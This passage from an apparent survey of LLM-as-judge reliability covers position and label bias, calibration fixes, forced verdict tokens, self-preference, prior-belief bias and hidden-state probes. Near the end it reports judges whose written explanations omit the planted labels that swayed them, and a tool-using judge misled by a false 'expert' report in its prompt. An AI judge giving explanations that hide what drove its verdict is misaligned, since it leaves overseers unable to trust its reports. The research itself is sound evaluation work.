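To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its letter, they either shuffled the letters, so that B could stand beside any option, or removed them and had the model choose an option by its text. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions. For GPT-3.5 this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias came from the letters. Some other models remained strongly biased toward certain positions. The results for the open models are harder to interpret, because without letters they had to be scored by the average probability of each option's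 text, which brings back the problems of string probability.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in accuracy between any two positions of the correct answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
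| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is usually smaller in large models, and brief reasoning often reduces it further. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made DeepSeek-V3.2 much more sensitive to position. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so these figures combine the effects of position and letter.

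### Dividing out a label's advantage

If a model favors a label regardless of content, researchers can try to measure that bias and remove it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-3. The prompt showed two reviews marked as positive or negative and asked for the sentiment of a third. The researchers then replaced the third review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

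Like the correction for surface form competition, Zhao and colleagues' *contextual calibration* divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the verdict changes to negative. "Calibration" here means zeroing an instrument, as with a kitchen scale, rather than matching stated confidence to accuracy.

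"Calibrate Before Use" traced GPT-3's bias toward certain labels to three causes: the label was frequent in the prompt's examples, it appeared near the end of the prompt, or it was a common word in the training text. On a topic-sorting task where every topic was equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". These biases usually just shifted the probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, counting a review as positive when its probability passed 50% produced many false positives, but raising the cutoff to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the probabilities ranked the reviews well even though the verdicts were poor.

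Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated the advantage from real questions instead of an empty one. Their method, PriDe, treats the probability of a label as a product of two parts:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option beside it})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each option is paired once with each label, the content adds the same total to every label, and any remaining difference between labels comes from the prior. With two answers, this is the additive model behind order averaging, and the prior is the slot effect $b$, which here includes any effect of the letter. PriDe saves computation by estimating the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applying the average estimate to the rest, so the model answers each of those only once.

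The judge in the earlier worked example would pick the first of two equal answers 71% of the time. Suppose it gives the first answer in a new pair a probability of 0.65. The correction divides 0.65 by 0.71 and 0.35 by 0.29, then rescales the results to add up to one, which lowers the first answer's probability to 0.43. The corrected verdict favors the second answer because the judge Favored the first less strongly than it would have if the two were equal.

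PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. We'd expect this from removing a modest constant bias, which can reverse only narrow preferences.

### When the bias is not constant

An input that looks empty to a person may still influence a model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If the sentence and the question are both replaced with "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward "yes". Dividing the model's scores by that result to correct them introduces a new bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) had proposed random words from the dataset as a better neutral input, but Zhou and colleagues found that these failed on the same task.

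Neutral inputs can also mislead when a judge compares several texts. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical answers and allowed them to declare a tie. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text, but named a winner in all 80 trials with empty or whitespace-only answers. When given 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same slot in both orders for 58 of them. The trials with identical ordinary answers had shown no sign of this bias.

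Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtract that average. If most reviews in the batch are positive, this removes some genuine sentiment along with the bias. For a judge, randomizing the order of the answers avoids this problem. Over many pairs, the better answer is equally likely to be in either slot, so an average that favors the first slot must come from the format.

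A correction may still not work on other material. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that PriDe's estimates transferred fairly well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. A judge's bias can vary more between setups. Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favored the second answer on the summaries in *BayesJudge*, but *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that it had only a small position bias on MT-Bench. The prompts and the texts both differed, so either could explain the change.

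All these corrections also assume that order does not affect how the model interprets the answers. But a judge that has just read a correct solution may more easily detect the mistake in the next one, and subtracting a constant cannot undo that change in interpretation.

Even a successful correction may not make verdicts better. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that grade a single text by choosing from a list of scores, and found that the order of the scores affected the grade. Balancing the order removed this effect and changed which candidate ranked first, but it did not always bring the grades closer to human ones.

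### Forcing a verdict too early

Some programs compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the model's first output token, even if the model was about to write something else. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used evaluation tool, computes its main score from the probabilities of a single token.

Villuri and colleagues compared this forced read with the verdict the model reaches if it can continue writing. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and three sizes of Qwen3 on JudgeBench and LLMBar. The prompt asked for exactly one character. When allowed to continue, the model could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not reached a verdict by then.

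They first measured how often a judge's most likely first token was a verdict in both orders of the answers, and then how often the verdict flipped when the answers swapped places. In the last column of the table, the program lets the model write only when its first token is not a verdict.

| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Starts with a verdict | Flips, forced read | Flips, writing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
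| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

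Whether a judge starts with a verdict depends on the model, the task and the labels. Qwen3-8B always started with one on LLMBar's short comparisons, but on only half of JudgeBench's technical questions. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised that share by 17 percentage points.

Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 cases in which a Qwen3 judge did not start with a verdict in both orders. The verdict flipped in 89.7% of them under the forced read, compared with 47.5% after the judge had written. With only two verdicts and no ties, a flip means the judge chose the same slot both times. Of the 829 flips under the forced read, 827 went to the first slot. The first slot always had the first label, so the judge could be favoring either the slot or the label, but the pattern appeared with all three sets of labels.

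Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. The two results are compatible because the judges' accuracy on the uncommitted pairs was close to chance by either method. Over both orders, a judge that guesses at random is right half the time, and so is one that always picks the first slot, but the random judge flips half the time and the other flips every time. The forced read therefore mostly replaced unsystematic errors with a consistent leaning toward the first slot. This can badly distort a measurement of position bias while making little difference to a count of correct verdicts.

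Forced reading explains only part of the position bias in the table. Llama-3.1-8B almost always started with a verdict and still flipped on 58.2% of pairs.

A first token that looks like a verdict can also differ from the model's final verdict. Some judges opened with "X" but chose Y after giving their reasoning. This happened in 5.5% of the cases checked for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B.

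All five judges are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the difference between the two methods was measurable only in Qwen3. Phi-3.5-mini had just 18 uncommitted pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had one. The researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The difference might disappear with a stronger model or a prompt better suited to one-token answers. But an earlier study of multiple-choice questions, *Look at the Text* (2024), had a similar result. It found that instruction-tuned models were more robust than their first-token probabilities had suggested.

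Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge starts with a verdict, and having it write out a response only when it doesn't. In their tests, the second step avoided 85.5% of the writing.

### Verdict tokens after written reasoning

Letting the judge reason first avoids forcing an early verdict, but it changes what the verdict's probability measures. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that label a set of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. Xu wanted to know whether judges that wrongly took a side had given "conflicting" almost as much probability as the side they chose.

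The open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b had to write its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the model took a side although the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and that word was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

Xu's explanation, much like the one Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, is that the model had already stated its conclusion in its written reasoning, so the verdict token only repeated it. After a sentence such as "the evidence therefore refutes the claim", almost any competent writer would put "refutes" next, whether or not the reasoning was sound, so the token's probability measures how well the verdict follows from the text before it.

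The model may have noticed the conflict even if it gives "conflicting" a tiny probability at that point. In another experiment, Xu had the judges list the evidence on each side before deciding. In 27 of the 58 cases where gpt-oss-120b still wrongly took a side, its own list included evidence for the other side.

Xu also tried forcing a one-letter answer, but this did not recover the missing uncertainty. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text, and the other verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. The letter was also not always the first token.

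Written reasoning can also make disagreements between the two orders more extreme. Wang and colleagues compared judges' scores for the same pair in each order. Judging without written reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, which gives extra weight to large disagreements, even where it increased the average difference. If reasoning pushes each score close to 0 or 1, a judge that favors a different answer in each order will give nearly opposite scores.

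This seems to conflict with the finding by Li, Li and colleagues that reasoning usually reduces position bias. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can work out the answer to an exam question whatever order the options come in. When two answers are close in quality, reasoning may only make the model commit firmly to one of them, and the order can influence which one.

### Where format decides the verdict

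In the additive model, swapping the answers changes the verdict only if the slot effect is larger than the content effect. Flips should therefore be most common when the answers are close in quality, even if the slot effect is equally strong for every pair. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern, with position bias most pronounced when the quality gap is small.

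A judge can have a strong habit of choosing one position and still recognize quality well. Usami and colleagues tested this by building pairs in which one answer met between zero and five more of a task's requirements than the other. When the answers were equal, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs, but it picked the better answer 61% of the time when the gap was one requirement and every time when it was five. Qwen2.5-14B chose by position for 32 of the 60 equal pairs, yet it was right every time when the gap was one requirement.

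Suppressing a model's habit of picking a winner can also suppress useful judgments. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from choosing a winner between equal answers, which it had done in 26% of trials. But its success rate on pairs with the smallest quality gap fell from 94% to 50%, because it now called many of them ties.

Norman and colleagues found a similar link with difficulty in a larger group of judges, with built-in reasoning switched off. Among 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The flip rate of GPT-4o-mini, which matched 68% of JudgeBench's labels when ties were excluded, rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched about 96% of the labels, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Difficulty therefore has to be defined relative to each judge, because these two usually chose the right answer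 on JudgeBench, while many MT-Bench pairs differ only in ways that people disagree about.

Some verdicts flip for reasons other than the order. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and cases, and the verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases. Repeating each order several times helps estimate this background variation, but repetition alone cannot detect a habit. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that Qwen3-8B had the strongest position bias, although its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

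A flip shows that format affected the verdict for that pair more than content did. The judge may have had no preference based on content, or one too weak to overcome the habit. A strong habit can hide a real preference almost completely. When Liu and colleagues fitted a model of a judge's choices that left out position, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect grew from 0 to 4. When they included position, the estimate stayed at 1.

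## Experiments that separate quality from familiar wording and prior belief

Swapping the order of two answers cannot reveal that a judge always chooses the more familiar wording, so researchers also vary the content of the answers. They use similar experiments to test whether a judge favors claims it already accepts or answers that carry a flattering label.

### Familiar wording and a judge's own answers

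For an answer of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, a model's perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Models mostly generate tokens they assign high probability, so a model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model.

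Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this fact to explain *self-preference*, the tendency of judges to rate their own answers too highly. They proposed that judges favor familiar text in general, including their own answers. A judge would then not need to recognize its own work to overrate it.

They first measured self-preference on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared the answers of two chatbots. Eight models served as judges. Each wrote an explanation before its verdict, and the researchers averaged the verdict probabilities over both orders. They then took the pairs that included the judge's own answer and calculated

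$$\text{bias}=P(\text{judge agrees}\mid\text{people preferred its answer})-P(\text{judge agrees}\mid\text{people preferred the other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer and in 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, is its bias toward its own answers. Two small open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, were also clearly biased. The other models had a bias close to zero, and three of them slightly undervalued their own answers.

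To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexity differed. Four of six open models chose the lower-perplexity answer more often than people did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up. For four of the six, the win rate at a given perplexity difference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

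The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they could not test their explanation on the model with by far the strongest bias. One of their open models, Oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation badly. It favored low-perplexity answers more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers, yet its self-preference was slightly negative.

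Perplexity is also a poor measure of wording alone. After a question about Germany's capital, "Berlin" has low perplexity because the model knows the answer. A judge with no stylistic habits would therefore still tend to choose low-perplexity answers. Comparing judges with people controls for this only if the people know at least as much as the judge. That was probably true for the small models in this study but may not be for current ones.

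### When the judge's own answer may be better

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 (88%) of the 2,238 pairs used to calculate its bias score. Because the split is so uneven, even an impartial judge could get a positive score if it sometimes made mistakes. Many of GPT-4's wins would have been clear and easy to judge. A larger share of its rare losses may have been narrow or the result of a careless vote, so a judge would disagree with people more often on those pairs.

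Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point to a related problem that remains even when the correct answer is known. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it will pick its own about half the time, even with no preference for its own work.

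Their remedy is a control in which the judge's own answer does not appear. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and find another model's wrong answer to it. The judge compares each wrong answer with the same better answer, and the researchers subtract one verdict probability from the other:

$$\Delta s=s(\text{own wrong answer})-s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

On MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, a difference of only 0.3 points from what it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and those of other models 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 points.

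Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The result reversed for news summaries, where GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on another.

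The averages obscure strong preferences in some models. On a set of mathematics problems, the control removed 98.8% of self-preference on average, but that average counts models that preferred other models' wrong answers as reductions of more than 100%. On the same set, Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by 20 points, although this result comes from only 20 problems. On MMLU, the remaining preference in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

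Some of this remainder could come from mistaken beliefs. A model that has learned a false date will write it in its answer and later choose the answer that contains it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so a shared wrong answer is unlikely to explain the whole remainder. The researchers did not measure perplexity, and familiar phrasing or reasoning could explain part of it.

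### Removing the wording, and keeping the answer fixed

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each model's wording from the comparison by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a single story from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The models' preferences were still recognizable enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

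The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing where they came from. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so the gap may reflect quality rather than self-preference. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower than the others. Chae and colleagues dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, then adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

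Labeling a selection as the judge's own was enough to bring back a preference for it. The researchers chose selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under that label. In a second experiment with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the scores for feasibility.

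Chae and colleagues take these results as evidence against the familiarity hypothesis. The label result shows that self-preference can arise without any difference in the text. The blind result is weaker evidence, because choosing familiar ingredients is not the same as writing familiar sentences. The researchers did not measure perplexity, and their design removed most of the differences in wording that could have affected it.

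With full answers, blind self-preference can be large. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared its rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven:

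$$\text{rank bias}=\text{average rank from the other judges}-\text{rank from its own model}$$

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the rank bias is 2. The bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Removing the grading criteria from the prompt left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26.

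The results for Claude Opus 5 show why a simple win rate would be misleading. It ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also placed them near the top, at about 2.0 on average. Its rank bias was 0.97, close to the maximum possible, since no answer can rank higher than first. Both Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below the competing ones, but still placed them higher than the other judges did.

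Because every judge ranks the same answer, the rank bias cancels out the answer's quality but not differences in the judges' standards. A model whose standard for medical answers includes opening with warnings will write such answers and also rank them highly. Wataoka and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. GPT-4 may have been applying its own standard for a careful reply rather than favoring familiar phrases.

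A model may also favor its own medical answers because they recommend the treatment it believes is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so we cannot tell from their results whether a model or its seven critics ranked an answer more accurately. Their finding is compatible with that of Roytburg and colleagues, because a judge can rank its own answers higher than other judges do without favoring its own wrong answers much more than other wrong ones.

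In the medical study, the bias fell slightly when the models were named, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. In the story experiment, the label "your own selection" increased the bias. A judge may not connect a product name with itself, or its developer may have trained it to be careful with names, but neither study tests these explanations.

### Perplexity across languages

Translation can also separate familiarity from quality, because it can keep an answer's meaning while making the wording much less familiar to the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The prompt told the seven judge models to ignore language, but most still leaned toward the English answer when the question was in English.

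To test whether perplexity explained this, the researchers had to compare answers without penalizing phrasing that the judge would never use. They first had the judge write its own answer to the question. GPT-4.1 then fitted each exam answer into the judge's phrasing, and the researchers calculated perplexity only for the words that carried the answer.

For M-Prometheus-14B, an open model built to judge text in many languages, the difference in log perplexity between two answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the strength of the model's preference. A correlation of −0.35 means perplexity accounts for about 12% of the variation in preferences. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

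Zhou and colleagues measured this remaining effect by predicting the preferences first from perplexity alone and then from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the predictions most for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. This is fairly good evidence that a preference for English is more than a preference for low perplexity. The improvement probably overstates the effect of language, though, because their perplexity measure is noisy, as they acknowledge, and any familiarity it misses can be attributed to language.

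Even the weak correlation may not come from a habit, because it reflects the judge's knowledge of the correct answers as well as any preference for fluent text. Familiarity may contribute to verdicts, but the evidence does not support the claim that it is the main cause of self-preference.

### Claims that the judge already accepts

Other experiments test whether a judge can set aside what it has learned. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate an argument's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. A persuasive argument can have a false conclusion, so a judge must separate the quality of the argument from its own view of the claim.

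In one pair of arguments, each was a single sentence with no evidence. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, while human raters gave both a 1. The model's output praised the second argument for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although the sentence contained neither.

The same pattern appeared in every model. With one version of the prompt, negating claims that the dataset classed as harmful raised the average score by 2.51 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.78 for Qwen3-4B. The largest gaps reached about 3.4 points. Some bare assertions that fitted a model's training scored higher than well-built arguments for the other side.

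None of four prompts eliminated the bias, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. The judges often described the flaw correctly but ignored it when scoring. Zahraei and colleagues examined eight models' explanations for scoring bare assertions 5 or higher. Of these explanations, 88% mentioned that evidence was missing, and most of the others cited a vague scientific consensus.

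To rule out the possibility that true claims really are more persuasive, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there was no truth to know. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. These examples are among the most extreme, and the average reported shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points.

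This experiment shows that training can change a judge's scores without giving it any true information. It does not fully separate belief from familiarity, because a model trained on a thousand documents praising Anvik will also assign higher probability to praise of him. The bleach example has the same problem, since the negated claim may well have the higher string probability.

The effect also appeared when the judges graded essays and debates. Gemma-2-9b scored well-written essays 3.40 points lower when they reached a conclusion it rejected, even though the essays had the same structure. Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of the conditions across these tasks.

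Training on human preferences may strengthen the effect. Zahraei and colleagues tested the open model Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. For misinformation, the gap was 2.44 points after the model had learned to imitate example replies, 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and 3.14 after the final stage. The training that makes a model more useful as an assistant may make it harder for the model to judge an argument apart from its conclusion.

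### A reference that contradicts the judge

Comparing an answer with a reference leaves no room for interpretation, unlike judging persuasiveness. In many evaluations, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. It could do this without any knowledge of the subject.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, for example swapping a famous goalkeeper's name for that of an unrelated person. The judge then saw two candidates, and should have accepted the one that matched the new reference and rejected the one that matched the old. The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows results for school science questions with two kinds of wrong reference: a random one of the same type,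 and a plausible one that GPT-5 suggested.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, random wrong reference | Loss with a plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 points |

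A judge that rejected every candidate would be right half the time. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than that with random references, so it must have accepted the old answer in at least 27.6% of cases even though that answer differed from the reference. Across the judges, the most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the wrong reference.

The judges could follow a reference that disagreed with the dataset if it matched their own answer. Lee and colleagues found questions on which a judge's answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore handle the task and the format, but failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned.

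The strength of the conflict also mattered. Judges followed wrong references more readily on facts that change quickly, which a model probably knows less well. They had more trouble when the wrong reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. If judges simply preferred familiar names, the reverse would seem more likely, since a famous name should make the candidate containing it more attractive.

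These results count against the view that verdicts reflect only verbal habits. A fixed preference for certain words, lengths or positions cannot explain why a judge follows a reference that matches its own answer more readily than one that contradicts it. The judge's stored information about the subject affects its verdict, even when it is instructed not to use that information. A score meant to measure whether a candidate matches a reference therefore partly measures whether the candidate is true according to the judge's stored information.

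A random reference can be so absurd that a sensible person might suspect a mistake in the answer key, and ignoring it may then be reasonable outside an experiment. But the prompt defined correctness by the reference, and GPT-5 followed it nearly every time. Its largest loss on any of the four datasets was 2.8 points, so recent models may ignore the reference much less often.

Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. On the science questions with random references, a more direct instruction reduced its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it recalled more of its own knowledge and then relied on it. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

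### Planted cues and the judges' explanations

Researchers can also leave both answers unchanged and add a claim about their origin. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt included a label for each answer, such as a date of 1950 for the first and 2025 for the second. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often each judge picked the first answer when it had the favored label. They also counted how many of the judges' explanations of their choices mentioned the label.

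The table shows the results for stories.

| Judge | Shift toward "2025" | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift toward "educated" author | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
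| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |

A newer date might be a fair reason to prefer a factual answer, because old information can be out of date, but it is a much worse reason to prefer a story. Judges also favored text labeled as written by a human over text labeled as written by a language model, and they almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. For factual answers, the label "expert" affected GPT-4o's judgments more than the label "human" did.

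Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect. Exchanging "male" and "female" moved the choices by six points or less in either direction, with no consistent pattern. The judges therefore respond to particular associations, such as the one between education and good writing, rather than to any extra information. Such an association counts as a prior here because the researchers assigned the labels without regard to which answer was better.

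How often a model mentioned a label was only loosely related to how much the label affected its choices. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only three points. It mentioned the date in 57% of explanations, and swapping the dates shifted its choices by 32 points. Someone judging bias from the explanations would have raised a false alarm about ethnicity and, in the story experiment, missed most of the bias.

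The prompt's format made candid explanations less likely. It asked for the choice before the reason, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. For the factual answers, it also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which encouraged the judge to explain its choice in those terms. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often, but mentioning them would not guarantee a better choice. The explanations that Zahraei and colleagues collected show that a judge can acknowledge a problem and still give a score that ignores it.

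A cue can also affect judges that have access to evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can use tools to check another AI system's work. In one example, a judge evaluating a database migration confirmed that all 200 rows had moved and, without a cue, scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false report from an "expert" said to have screened the run beforehand, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

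## Probes that read preferences from a judge's hidden states

A judge's explanation can mention a flaw that its score doesn't reflect. Researchers use probes to look for such information in the judge's hidden states, which may encode it even when it doesn't appear in the output.

### Building a probe from contrast pairs

Maiya and colleagues turn each comparison $i$ into a contrast pair, with one version ending in the claim that Choice 1 is better and the other in the claim that Choice 2 is. They save the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each version, "1" or "2", which gives the vectors $\phi_i^{(1)}$ and $\phi_i^{(2)}$.

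The next step, *centering*, subtracts from each vector the average of all vectors with the same ending, $\mu^{(1)}$ or $\mu^{(2)}$. Subtracting one centered vector from the other then gives a single difference for each comparison:

$$d_i=\big(\phi_i^{(1)}-\mu^{(1)}\big)-\big(\phi_i^{(2)}-\mu^{(2)}\big)$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. For one comparison, the vectors are (5.0, 2.3) after "1" and (5.0, 0.9) after "2", and the averages over the whole dataset are (4.0, 2.0) and (4.0, 1.0). Subtracting the averages gives the centered vectors (1.0, 0.3) and (1.0, −0.1), so their difference $d_i$ is (0, 0.4). The first number, which might reflect the topic, cancels out. The second number originally differed by 1.4, of which 1.0 is the usual difference between the two endings and 0.4 is specific to this comparison.

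Centering also removes some position bias. If a model favors "Choice 1" regardless of what the answers contain, that bias adds the same amount to every difference, and subtracting the averages removes it.

If the researchers have labels showing which answers are better, they use logistic regression to fit the probe's weights $w$. The probe is like the one described earlier, but it takes $d_i$ instead of the hidden state and has no constant. With weights of (0, 3), it would give Choice 1 in the example above a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 0.77.

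Without labels, the probes use the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component). This direction sorts the comparisons into two groups but does not show in which group Choice 1 is better. A few labeled pairs would be enough to identify that group.

On MT-Bench, the accuracy of supervised probes, which are trained with labels, rises gradually across the model's layers and levels off 40–50% of the way through. The accuracy of unsupervised probes jumps from near chance to almost its maximum at a single point in the first half of the model, and the jump comes earlier in larger models. An unsupervised probe can find the information only where it stands out from everything else in the hidden states, whereas labels let a supervised probe find it wherever it is present.

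### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

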